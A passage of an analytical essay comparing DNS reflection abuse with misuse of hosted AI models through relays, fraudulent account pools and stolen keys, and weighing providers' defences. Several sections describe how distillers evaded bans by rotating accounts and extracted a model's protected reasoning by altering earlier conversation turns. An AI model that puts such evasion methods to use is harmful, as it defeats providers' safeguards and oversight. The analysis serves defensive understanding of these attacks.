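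A relay can also save money by giving customers less than they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three shadow APIs by comparing their answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the relays. Poor answers alone don't prove that a relay has substituted a cheaper model, and the researchers treat even a close match with a different model as supporting evidence, not proof.

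Some customers save less than the advertised discounts suggest, because relays can bill them for extra tokens. For identical requests, five of the relays in *What the Middleman Delivers* reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did.

Every request also leaves a copy on the relay, and those records may be worth money. They can include code, long conversations and answers that a person has checked, all useful for training AI models. Qian reports that several Chinese developers described the low prices as a way to attract customers and the records as the real source of profit. She found no firm evidence of how often operators sell the records or who buys them.

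Much of the evidence on this market comes from its own participants. Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that Lenhard relied mainly on a single Chinese forum thread. Its posters have reasons to exaggerate, so their stories of sellers who earn fortunes deserve little weight. The price lists are easier to check, and Qian, working independently, agrees with Lenhard on how the market works.

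### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

Some customers want a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them, a practice called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic and other providers prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Together, that is over 16 million exchanges, or about 690 per account.

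According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, which spread requests over many accounts on Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers. This mix fits Qian's picture of AI companies as customers in a larger market.

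Individual prompts could look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's requests also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would be useful for teaching another model to reason.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns partly through network addresses and data attached to the requests. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, and Anthropic says it traced them to particular researchers. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with the company's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic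 model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic's totals are probably reliable, because it can count the exchanges on its own service. Its attribution of them to particular companies is less certain. That takes more inference, and Anthropic describes its evidence but doesn't publish the records outsiders would need to check it. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. But it could be wrong about who the customers were and still be right that a network with 20,000 accounts existed.

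### Later allegations and the replies

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusations in February. The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3 and American officials accused the company of distilling American models to build it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for that claim.

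China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as well. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said they "lack any actual evidence" and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also complained that the accusers ignored how quickly Chinese models followed American ones. That argument is weak if a company can redirect its requests to a new American model within a day, as Anthropic says MiniMax did. However, the ministry was responding to the claims about Kimi K3, not to Anthropic's February account.

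In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the three companies that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It says the companies used direct accounts, cloud platforms, transfer stations, premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers, and third-party aggregators that automatically hide information about the user. The agencies list many of the models they believe the companies copied, but like Anthropic, they give little evidence that readers can use to check the attribution.

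In the same month, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. This campaign was about nine times the size of the three February campaigns combined. At the peak, each account sent an average of about 860 requests a day, or fewer than one a minute. Anthropic had disrupted activity by seven Chinese AI companies, according to a wire report carried by WDEZ, an American radio station.

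Anthropic also described a kind of relay that its owner runs without telling users. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic alleged that Chinese AI companies had sent their customers' prompts to Claude through fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as their own. By Anthropic's account, some of those prompts contained sensitive military and government information. If the allegation is right, the people who typed them had no reason to think an American company would receive them.

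### The Team Cymru scan

Anthropic could see the accounts on its service but had only a partial view of the relays behind them. Team Cymru, a company that analyzes internet traffic, searched the internet for the relays themselves. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data. The total later passed 80,000, but the market may not have grown that fast, because further searching would also find relays that had been there all along.

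The first 10,867 relays were on 457 networks, and no company hosted more than about 11% of them, so even the largest host could remove at most about 1,200. The researchers gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI providers.

They also measured traffic at 304 relays that used a few US hosting companies. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to these relays. Users at these addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

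Traffic between relays and Anthropic was far more lopsided. Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru considers this consistent with large-scale automated use, but it could not see the prompts or answers, so it could not tell whether anyone was distilling the model.

The ratio also isn't clear evidence of distillation, which depends on collecting a model's answers. An ordinary programming assistant can also upload much more than it downloads, because it may resend long files and the earlier conversation with every step and receive only a few lines of code. The 81 gigabytes are also far less than the 14 terabytes that users uploaded to the 304 relays. Most of that traffic probably went on to other providers, cloud platforms or further relays, and the direct connections to Anthropic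 provide no information about it.

Team Cymru's scan probably missed many relays. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays it found ran one of two related programs, but almost every relay that Lenhard examined ran one of two other programs, as did most of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found. The scan's total counts servers, and one operator can run many of them, so the number of businesses is probably much smaller than 80,000.

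### How many relays are unwitting

Nearly all the relays in Team Cymru's first count were set up deliberately. Someone had to install software made for sharing AI accounts, connect accounts to it and issue keys to users. The newer of the two programs can bill each user separately and let other software use the subscriptions. Its web page lists 26 commercial sponsors, 15 of which sell access to models through relays and two of which sell accounts. Some people may have installed the software only to share a subscription with friends or colleagues, but even they would know they were running a relay.

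By contrast, most of the transparent forwarders in DNS appear to be accidents. No similar count exists for companies that relay AI requests unknowingly. Microsoft described three break-ins, and the decoy servers recorded the people looking for exposed systems, not the systems themselves. The largest counted population of AI relays was set up deliberately, but no one knows what share of all AI relays run without their owners' knowledge.

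That share also depends on whether one counts servers or account holders. A pool operator knows that the server is a relay, but some of the accounts may belong to people who know nothing about it. Team Cymru believes that the merchants who supply accounts exploit promotional offers and may also steal credentials. Lenhard likewise found that sellers route customers' requests through unprotected support chatbots. If 20 of a pool's 200 accounts are stolen, a scan counts one deliberate relay and misses the 20 unwitting account holders.

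Warnings to relay owners are likely to work less well than they did for DNS. Network operators gained nothing from their DNS forwarders, so many were willing to remove them once researchers got in touch. A company with a stolen key or an exposed gateway has the same reason to act, but a reseller would lose its business by complying and can move to another host if its current one shuts it down.

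## Three views of what the resolver case says about AI

Research on DNS reflection has developed separately from research on AI relays, and none of the work described so far compares the two. Koch and colleagues write about DNS, and Anthropic and Lenhard write about AI.

A reader could draw three different lessons from the resolver case. On the leverage view, AI misuse grows the way reflection attacks do, because attackers can spread their requests over many separately counted sources. On the fraud view, the resemblance between the two cases is superficial, and stolen payment cards and hijacked cloud accounts are better guides to AI misuse. On the concentration view, the most important fact about both services is that a few companies handle most of the traffic and can therefore stop most of the abuse. Each view combines arguments from people who wrote about only one of the two cases and have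 not endorsed the whole view.

### The leverage view

If an operator allows each counted source *L* requests a second, and an attacker can use *n* sources, the most the attacker can send is

*n* × *L*

The operator sets *L*, but the attacker has a large influence on *n*. In the ten-forwarder experiment, *n* was the number of Google sites that kept separate counts for the same address. For a hosted model, *n* is the number of accounts. Operators can't solve the problem by making *L* very small, because shared addresses and popular apps need a high limit.

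The supply of relays determines how large *n* can get. Most reflection attacks use only 10 to 1,000 devices, according to earlier research that Koch and colleagues cite, while about 340,000 transparent forwarders in 79 countries lead to Google's resolver alone. These forwarders also tend to stay in place. In the second half of 2024, a quarter of the address blocks that contained them appeared in every weekly scan, a larger share than for any other kind of open DNS device. Closing a few hundred forwarders would therefore leave an attacker with almost as many to choose from.

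Anthropic describes a similar surplus of accounts in resale networks with "no single points of failure". Anthropic's September report says that Alibaba reached Claude mainly through two pools of fraudulent accounts, and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies have automated this kind of switch and spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider sees the whole operation. Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 relays, which suggests that replacements are easy to find.

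With enough accounts, each one can look almost idle. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 accounts. On average, that is

300,000 ÷ (5,380 × 10) ≈ 5.6 requests per account per day

Many people send a chatbot more than six requests in a morning. Some of the accounts were probably much busier than average, but any limit low enough to stop an account that sends six requests a day would also stop nearly every real customer.

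Relays for both services are also open to anyone who finds or pays for them. A transparent forwarder passes on anyone's query, and some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese technology company. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalog of attack techniques, warns that this mix of traffic makes malicious activity hard to detect and block. The entry cites Anthropic for this, so it shows that defenders take the problem seriously but isn't independent evidence of it.

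Attackers also have a reason to aim for the largest services. Koch and colleagues note that picking open resolvers at random often yields weak home equipment, whereas most transparent forwarders lead to powerful infrastructure. A distiller likewise gains most from the strongest models. Anthropic found that the February campaigns focused on the abilities that most distinguished Claude from its competitors, such as coding and using software tools. On the leverage view, then, the qualities that attract customers to a shared service also attract attackers, and limits on each source do little to change that.

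### The fraud view

Unlike a reflection attacker, someone who misuses a hosted model needs a credential, runs up a bill and receives the answers. According to the fraud view, the misuse of AI models is therefore a familiar crime applied to a new product, in which criminals steal access or obtain it by deception, and then use it or sell it.

The security industry already makes a comparison of this kind with the term "LLMjacking", which means using stolen credentials or exposed systems to run AI models at someone else's expense. The cloud security company Sysdig says the name comes from the similarity to cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on a victim's computers, and proxyjacking, in which they sell the use of a victim's internet connection. In the first documented LLMjacking attacks, which researchers described in mid-2024, the attackers stole cloud credentials and then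 checked which models they could use.

Two years later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) described an underground trade in credentials for AI models. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's security response business, had dealt with cases in finance, retail, technology and transportation that year. Google noticed a "division of labor" in which some criminals break into companies and others run "LLM mixers", services that pool the stolen access and resell it. Google expects criminals to favor LLMjacking over cryptojacking.

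*LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that one mixer offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google believes this service depends on stolen keys to make a profit. The owners of those keys receive the bills, which reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access.

Lenhard calls the problem "a new form of fraud", but any online shop would recognize the repeated free trials, stolen cards and disputed charges behind it. He found that pools contain accounts from consumer products built on AI models as well as accounts from the model providers. The pool's operator doesn't care which kind of account supplies the answers, so a small software company with a generous free trial may be a better target than a large provider with a fraud department.

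Even the distillation campaigns, which provide the best evidence for the leverage view, depend on fraud. Anthropic writes that distillers typically rely on networks of fake accounts created with stolen credit cards, login details and API keys. The same report describes a member of a criminal group whose business included both AI credentials and stolen card numbers. He searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside them, and he ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records.

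If this view is right, AI providers should learn from banks. A bank can't prevent every card theft, so it looks for purchases that don't fit the customer's habits, blocks the card and decides who bears the loss, all of which it can do without finding the thief. A model provider could likewise compare a key's current use with its history, alert the owner and cancel the key. The most important limit would then be on how much an account can spend before someone checks, since a thief who stays within a generous rate limit can still run up a large bill.

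### The concentration view

About three-quarters of transparent forwarders send queries to Google or Cloudflare. On the leverage view, that gives attackers a route to enormous capacity. But the two companies could also make most of these forwarders much less useful by changing their own rules, without finding the forwarders or persuading their owners to fix them.

The clearest such change would be to count queries across the whole service, as one large DNS provider says it already does. Koch and colleagues favor limits that ignore the source address, because attacks commonly come from many sources at once.

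Their data show concentration elsewhere in DNS as well, with more than half of the shielded resolvers belonging to three networks. The researchers are encouraged that so many transparent forwarders are in Brazil and India, because this reduces the number of operators they need to contact. They also cite a study of open resolvers which found that removing the most powerful 20% could reduce the potential for attacks by up to 80%.

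A model provider is in a stronger position against abuse than a resolver operator because it runs the model for every request and can examine the prompt and the answer. It also usually has payment details and a history for the account. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

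One of those methods protects Claude's reasoning, which the model may write before it answers. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning, but attackers found they could get Claude to reveal it by altering earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic now prevents new API accounts from making such changes on several recent models. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, this restriction applies to every API account.

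This rule restricts what any account can do, so a pool of 20,000 accounts can't get around it by spreading its requests more thinly, as it could with a rate limit. The company that runs the model can introduce such a rule by itself, even if it doesn't know who owns the accounts.

According to its September report, Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious activity to a particular organization so that it can act against all of that organization's accounts, instead of banning relay accounts one at a time. This is the closest equivalent to counting across all of a resolver's sites. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require customers to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't.

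Other measures make repeated attempts harder or more expensive. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the October announcement, describes tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

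A small number of providers can also share information. In February, Anthropic attributed some campaigns partly with help from industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Wes (2026), an analyst at the security company AlphaHunt, considers such cooperation the strongest long-term defense. He argues in *The Model Was Not Breached. It Was Mined* that when one provider tightens its controls, a distiller can move to another. He would therefore judge a defense by how hard it is for the distiller to rebuild its access across all providers, rather than by how many accounts each provider bans.

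Anthropic saw such a move when Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Supporters of the concentration view think this shows that a provider's defenses can work and that the few companies with the best models need to adopt them together.

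### Where the predictions differ

The views lead to different predictions, though Koch, Anthropic, Google and Lenhard did not make these predictions themselves. Two of the four points apply somewhat differently to DNS and AI. A resolver operator shares counts by adding up the queries that reach all its sites, while the provider of a hosted model would add up requests across the accounts and cloud platforms that one customer appears to be using. A new identity is very easy to get in DNS, but an AI provider can make it harder by asking for a verified payment card or proof of identity.

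| | Leverage view | Fraud view | Concentration view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which services do attackers prefer? | The largest and most capable, which also have the most relays | Those where access is easiest to steal or obtain by fraud, and easy to resell | Those with weaker defenses, once the leading operators have tightened theirs |
| What happens when operators share counts across sites? | Attackers lose the gain from using many sites, then look for more sources that the operator still counts separately | Little changes, because a stolen key works until someone cancels it | Abuse falls and stays low at each operator that does this |
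| What happens when new identities cost more? | Abuse shrinks, because attackers can afford fewer sources | Criminals open fewer false accounts and steal more real ones | Abuse falls at operators that raise the cost and moves to those that don't |
| Who acts first to stop abuse? | Network operators and relay owners, after researchers warn them | The account holder who notices the bill, or the bank or provider that notices unusual spending | The large operators, which can see patterns across their whole service |

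## Whether a limit per client works when requests come through relays

If an operator limits each client to 100 requests a minute, one person could still get 1,000 through in two ways, and the remedy for one does not work against the other.

### Separate counts and separate identities

In the first case, the operator has ten sites that each keep their own count. All 1,000 requests carry the same source address, but each site receives only 100 of them and refuses none. If the operator combined the counts, it could refuse the other 900. The ten-forwarder test worked this way. Google's sites together had enough information to detect the excess, but Google apparently didn't combine it.

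In the second case, the person has ten accounts and sends 100 requests from each. A single worldwide count does not help, because each account's count was already correct. It would show ten accounts at their limit and none above it, but the operator would still not know that one person controls all ten.

A reflection attacker can't easily vary the source address that a DNS resolver counts queries against, because the resolver also sends its answers to that address. To flood a victim, the attacker has to put the victim's address on the queries, or at least an address on the victim's network. An account with a model provider doesn't determine where the answer goes, because the provider replies over the connection that the request came in on, whichever account it charges.

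Separate counts can also be a problem for model providers, because the resale networks that Anthropic described use several companies' platforms, each with its own accounts and limits. But a shared count would help these platforms less than it would help Google's sites, which would all record an attack under the same address. A pool's accounts on two platforms may have no name, card or address in common, so the companies would have to work out which accounts belonged together before they could add up the requests.

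### What the provider can see behind a relay

An AI relay, like a recursive DNS forwarder but unlike a transparent one, sends each request under its own identity and passes the answer back, so the provider can count only the relay's total requests. OpenAI has complained, in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, that networks of unauthorized resellers help people evade its controls and hide who they are.

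Koch and colleagues consider the same problem for a private resolver that receives its queries through recursive forwarders. Every query arrives from a forwarder's address, so a limit by address would treat all of that forwarder's users as one client. They conclude that a limit on the resolver would help little and expect operators to put one on the forwarder, which can still distinguish its users. OpenAI similarly advises app companies to set limits for their own users. This approach works as long as the relay's operator is willing to cooperate.

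When the relay's owner won't cooperate, or doesn't know about the abuse, the provider can only tighten the limit on the whole relay. Suppose a relay forwards 10,000 requests a minute and 100 of them come from an abuser. If the provider limits the relay to 5,000 and the refusals fall at random, the abuser loses about 50 requests a minute and everyone else loses about 4,950. Innocent users get 99% of the refusals because they send 99% of the traffic, and a stricter limit wouldn't change that share.

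Whether this matters depends on who the other users are. A provider owes no service to the customers of a reseller that breaks its terms, although some of those customers may not know about the violation. The case is harder when a company's gateway is exposed, because its employees and customers have done nothing wrong but share a key with the intruders.

DNS specialists have trouble choosing a threshold even without relays. Koch and colleagues describe two published rules for detecting abuse. One flags an address that sends 10,000 packets a second for ten seconds. The other flags 12 packets in 45 seconds between the same pair of addresses and ports, or about one packet every four seconds. These rates differ by a factor of 37,500, though the rules don't count quite the same thing. Koch and colleagues warn that such rules could also block ordinary DNS traffic, and say that operators often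 hesitate to use them.

### The Sybil argument

John Douceur described the general problem of multiple identities in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks. In these networks, ordinary computers store one another's files and keep several copies of each in case one computer fails or its owner cheats. The copies offer no protection if the computers holding them are really one machine under several names.

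Douceur asked whether a computer could find out for itself that two strangers on a network were distinct. It could set every stranger a task that uses up some resource, such as a long calculation, and require them all to finish at the same time. But an attacker with a powerful machine can do the work of several weak ones. If *ρ* is the attacker's resources divided by those of the weakest participant the network accepts, the attacker can pass as

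⌊*ρ*⌋ participants

where the brackets mean rounding down. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest participant can pass as 50 participants. If the tests don't all happen at once, even this ceiling disappears, because the attacker can use the same machine to pass one test after another. Nor is it enough to let established members vouch for newcomers, since a large enough group of false members can vouch for more of them.

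He concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. He also noticed that some networks rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on ICANN, which coordinates the allocation of those addresses.

A model provider has an advantage over Douceur's networks because it is the central authority and can decide who gets an account. This helps only if the provider makes accounts hard to get. In the leverage view's formula, *n* × *L*, a rate limit fixes only *L*, the allowance of each account. The limit bounds the total if nobody can get more than a few accounts, or if another account costs more than its extra usage is worth. If neither is true, a lower limit mainly increases the number of accounts the abuser needs.

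The distillation campaigns of February 2026 averaged only about 690 exchanges per account, which shows how little each account may have to do. But the average varied widely between companies. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or about 17,000 per account if it had 200 and 3,400 if it had 999, the most that "hundreds" allows. In either case, the other two companies' accounts averaged fewer than 600.

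The average also leaves out time, which a rate limit depends on. Anthropic didn't publish how long the accounts were active. Sending 690 requests in one day means sending one about every two minutes, but spread over a year it means fewer than two a day. The size of an exchange also matters, since it can range from a single line to a long program with every step explained. So we can't tell from the published totals which limit, if any, would have stopped these accounts.

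### What providers count and why it is still useful

Anthropic and OpenAI set limits for each organization, and those limits differ by model. Other large providers have used similar units. According to Google's 2025 documentation, the Gemini API had limits for each project and model, so creating more keys within a project did not raise the customer's limits. Microsoft's Azure set quotas by subscription, region and model, and Amazon's Bedrock counted by account, region and model.

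A customer with systems in two regions may thus have two allowances. This resembles the separate counts at Google's DNS sites, but the cloud companies do it on purpose, because each region has a finite number of chips and the quotas divide them among the customers there.

Rate limits are best at dividing capacity. If a customer's faulty program repeats the same request in an endless loop, the limit stops it from slowing the service for everyone else. This works whether the customer is honest, careless or malicious, and the provider doesn't need to know who typed the request.

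Limits also work well against a thief who has one stolen key, because all of the thief's requests count against one account. Under Anthropic's monthly spending caps, the theft could cost a customer at most $500 a month on the lowest standard tier and $200,000 on the highest. A large customer needs a high cap for its own work, so it also needs someone to monitor its spending.

A rate limit gives the provider time to notice abuse, too. If an account can send 60 requests a minute and the provider closes it after two hours, it can send at most

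60 × 120 = 7,200 requests

An account banned after ten minutes could send at most 600 requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts associated with distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. Such fast detection makes the limit on each account much more useful, although the total number of requests still depends on how many accounts the distiller can open.

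### Identity checks at sign-up

The most direct way to reduce the number of accounts is to require something that is hard to obtain twice. In February, Anthropic announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it began checking government identity documents for organizations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through its API. Each document could verify only one organization every 90 days. Such a rule limits the supply of identities as well as making each one harder to obtain, which is what Douceur's argument requires.

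Weaker checks are cheap to pass. Many websites ask for a phone number, and sellers on an open market offer the use of numbers for this purpose. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks what these sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message on hundreds of platforms. The average price was about 8 cents with a Russian number, 10 cents with a British one, 26 cents with an American one and almost $5 with a Japanese one. The researchers argue that stricter rules on the sale of SIM cards would make fake accounts more expensive.

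A website can also influence the price of its accounts. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Kurt Thomas and colleagues studied the market for Google accounts that had passed a phone check. Prices fell by 30 to 40% as sellers relied heavily on free internet phone numbers, and they stayed low until Google penalized the phone carriers that appeared most often in the abuse.

These prices are for getting past phone checks on all kinds of websites. A check that requires a document or a payment card should cost more to defeat, but the discounts Lenhard found among resellers suggest that AI accounts are still cheap. A relay that sells a dollar of usage for a few cents can't be paying much for the accounts behind it.

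Identity checks require honest users to trust the provider or its contractor with a copy of a passport or driving license. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an intrusion at one of its contractors might have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Some people have no suitable document, and others, such as dissidents and journalists' sources, have good reasons not to link their names to what they ask a model.

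A check at sign-up also establishes only who opened the account. A verified company's account remains verified if a thief steals its key, and when a verified customer resells access, the provider knows who the reseller is but nothing about the reseller's customers.

### Identifiers for the people behind a relay

As another remedy, the relay can pass along some information about each user so that the provider can count users separately. OpenAI's safety identifiers do this. DNS has an older equivalent called EDNS Client Subnet, which Carlo Contavalli and colleagues documented in *Client Subnet in DNS Queries* (2016).

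EDNS Client Subnet was designed to make websites faster. A large website has servers in many places, and its authoritative DNS server is set up to direct each visitor to a nearby one. But when a visitor uses a public resolver, the query comes from the resolver, so the authoritative server may choose a server close to the resolver but far from the visitor. With EDNS Client Subnet, the resolver adds part of the visitor's address to the query. For a laptop at 7.7.7.7, it would normally send 7.7.7.0 and mark only the first three numbers as meaningful. This narrows the visitor's address to one of 256 neighboring addresses, which is usually enough to choose a good location.

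Even this partial address goes to organizations that would otherwise not receive it. Contavalli and colleagues recommended that DNS software leave the feature off by default and that operators turn it on only where their users clearly benefit. Users can ask a resolver not to send their address. Google's public resolver supports the feature, but Cloudflare chose not to send the partial address, for privacy reasons.

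An OpenAI safety identifier stands for one user and need not reveal their location, whereas a subnet covers up to 256 addresses and reveals roughly where they are. OpenAI advises hashing the user's name or email address to create the identifier, but this gives limited protection because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one the same way and look for matches.

A company can prevent this by mixing a secret value into each address before scrambling it. The same person then has unrelated identifiers in two apps. This is better for privacy, but the provider can no longer add up the person's use across both apps. The identifiers still help it block an abuser within one app.

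Neither system verifies the subnet that the resolver reports or the identifier that the app company supplies. Both companies and resolvers usually have a reason to be accurate, because a wrong subnet sends the resolver's user to a distant server, and an app company without proper identifiers may lose access for all its users when one of them misbehaves. A reseller that violates the provider's terms has no comparable reason. Identifiers passed on by customers are therefore most useful for relays that already cooperate, such as ordinary apps and companies whose support chatbots have been misused by strangers.

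### Linking accounts that behave as one

If a provider can't trust the information a relay sends, it can look for signs that several accounts belong together and apply one limit to the whole group. Anthropic has built tools to identify coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) to recognize patterns typical of distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes combining model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement, and treats coordinated campaigns separately from individual requests.

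This is the only one of the three remedies that handles the ten-account case without help from the person who opened the accounts. In the formula, *n* becomes the number of groups of accounts that the provider can't link to each other, rather than the number of accounts. An abuser who wants a larger total must then pay for accounts that also look unrelated, and a phone check is only a small part of that price.

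Linking accounts to one operation requires enough evidence from each account. In Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic found that the variety of account types made the accounts harder to recognize as one operation. Low activity also makes linking harder, because an account that sends a handful of ordinary requests a day provides little to compare with the others.

Links between accounts can also mislead. Students at one university may share a network, a deadline and an assignment, so hundreds of them may send almost the same question on the same evening. Employees of a firm may have separate accounts that all use the firm's credit card. If the provider gives such a group one person's allowance, it wrongly treats many people as one, as Google can when it applies its address limit to households that share an address. Payment details are probably better evidence than a shared network, and several independent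 signs are better than one.

A provider may correctly conclude that 5,000 accounts belong to one pool serving many customers, but still not know which requests came from a distiller and which came from a student. It can close the whole pool for breaking its terms. To find out who ran a particular campaign, it has to separate the pool's traffic by content and timing.

All of this requires the provider to compare payments, network data and behavior across its customers, most of whom are innocent. Customers can't see this comparison, unlike a request for a passport, so honest ones may never learn of it unless it gets them banned by mistake.

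### What Anthropic measured in October 2026

Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99 percent reduction is the strongest published evidence that a provider can weaken an attack sent through relays. But most of the measures behind it affect what an account can obtain rather than how many requests it can send.

The figure is also narrower than "data harvested" suggests, because it covers only Claude's reasoning, not its answers. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" had become 10 to 100 times lower. That range is wide, since distillers would now get between 10,000 and 100,000 reasoning tokens for every million they used to extract.

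Radar Digital explains that Anthropic calculated the reduction from its own estimates of how much reasoning distillers had extracted on its platform. Nobody outside the company has checked those estimates. They can include only activity that Anthropic recognized as distillation, so the reduction would look larger than it was if the new defenses stopped the conspicuous distillers but missed some discreet ones.

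Anthropic uses two-stage classifiers to detect requests that try to obtain protected reasoning, and puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, the classifiers could still mistakenly refuse up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic also restricts where reasoning can be used. According to 许, older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organization that made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5. The second restriction makes a pool less useful because it can't move reasoning between different organizations' accounts.

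The same set of defenses includes stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic introduced the measures at different times and published a single range for the result, so we can't tell how much the limits contributed. They may have done little on their own but helped the classifiers by reducing the number of attempts each account could make.

The number of attempts still matters when each one rarely succeeds, because successes add up. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, 10,000 attempts would produce 5,400 successes with the older model and 20 with the newer one. The test measures success per attempt, whereas Anthropic estimated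 how much text real distillers took, so the two companies' results can't be compared directly.

Neither figure measures how much less capable the distillers' models will be. In an evaluation by Anthropic that 许 describes, a model trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and a model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The complete reasoning clearly helped, but the model trained on summaries still programmed well. We can't tell how much of that ability came from Claude without knowing the same model's score before training. A 99% reduction in extracted reasoning could therefore mean a much smaller reduction in what a distiller gains, since anyone with a working account can still get answers and summaries.

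Honest customers lose the reasoning too. O'Shei objects that they pay for it and need it when a model works alone on a long task, because it often shows the first sign that the work is going wrong. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable. His objection is weaker where the provider still supplies a good summary, but a summary may omit the detail that would have prompted someone to stop the model.

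According to Radar Digital, Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the full set of defenses, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. The announcement came only six weeks after one of the main restrictions took effect for new API accounts.

The result also provides almost no information about other misuse. Someone who uses a stolen key to write malicious software wants the finished program and has little use for the reasoning behind it. The same is true of most people who buy cheap access from a reseller to get help with their code. Protecting the reasoning doesn't keep either group from getting the answers they want, and the owner of the stolen key still gets the bill. To show how common or costly these kinds of misuse are, Anthropic would need to publish different measurements, such as how long a stolen key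 keeps working, how much a thief spends before someone cancels the key, and what share of traffic comes from resale pools.

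## What the attacker multiplies, and who pays for it

An attack through DNS resolvers multiplies the traffic that reaches a victim. Someone who misuses a hosted model instead gains more answers for the same money or the ability to do work that would otherwise take more skill or more people. In both cases, others bear much of the burden, and how long the abuse lasts depends partly on whether they can stop it.

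### Bytes, money and skill

The DNS gain is easy to calculate. A 70-byte query that triggers a 2,800-byte answer has an amplification factor of 40. The same calculation for AI traffic gives a very different result. The 17 relays that Team Cymru saw connecting directly to Anthropic sent 58 bytes for each byte they received, Markovic reports, so their amplification factor was

1 ÷ 58 ≈ 0.017

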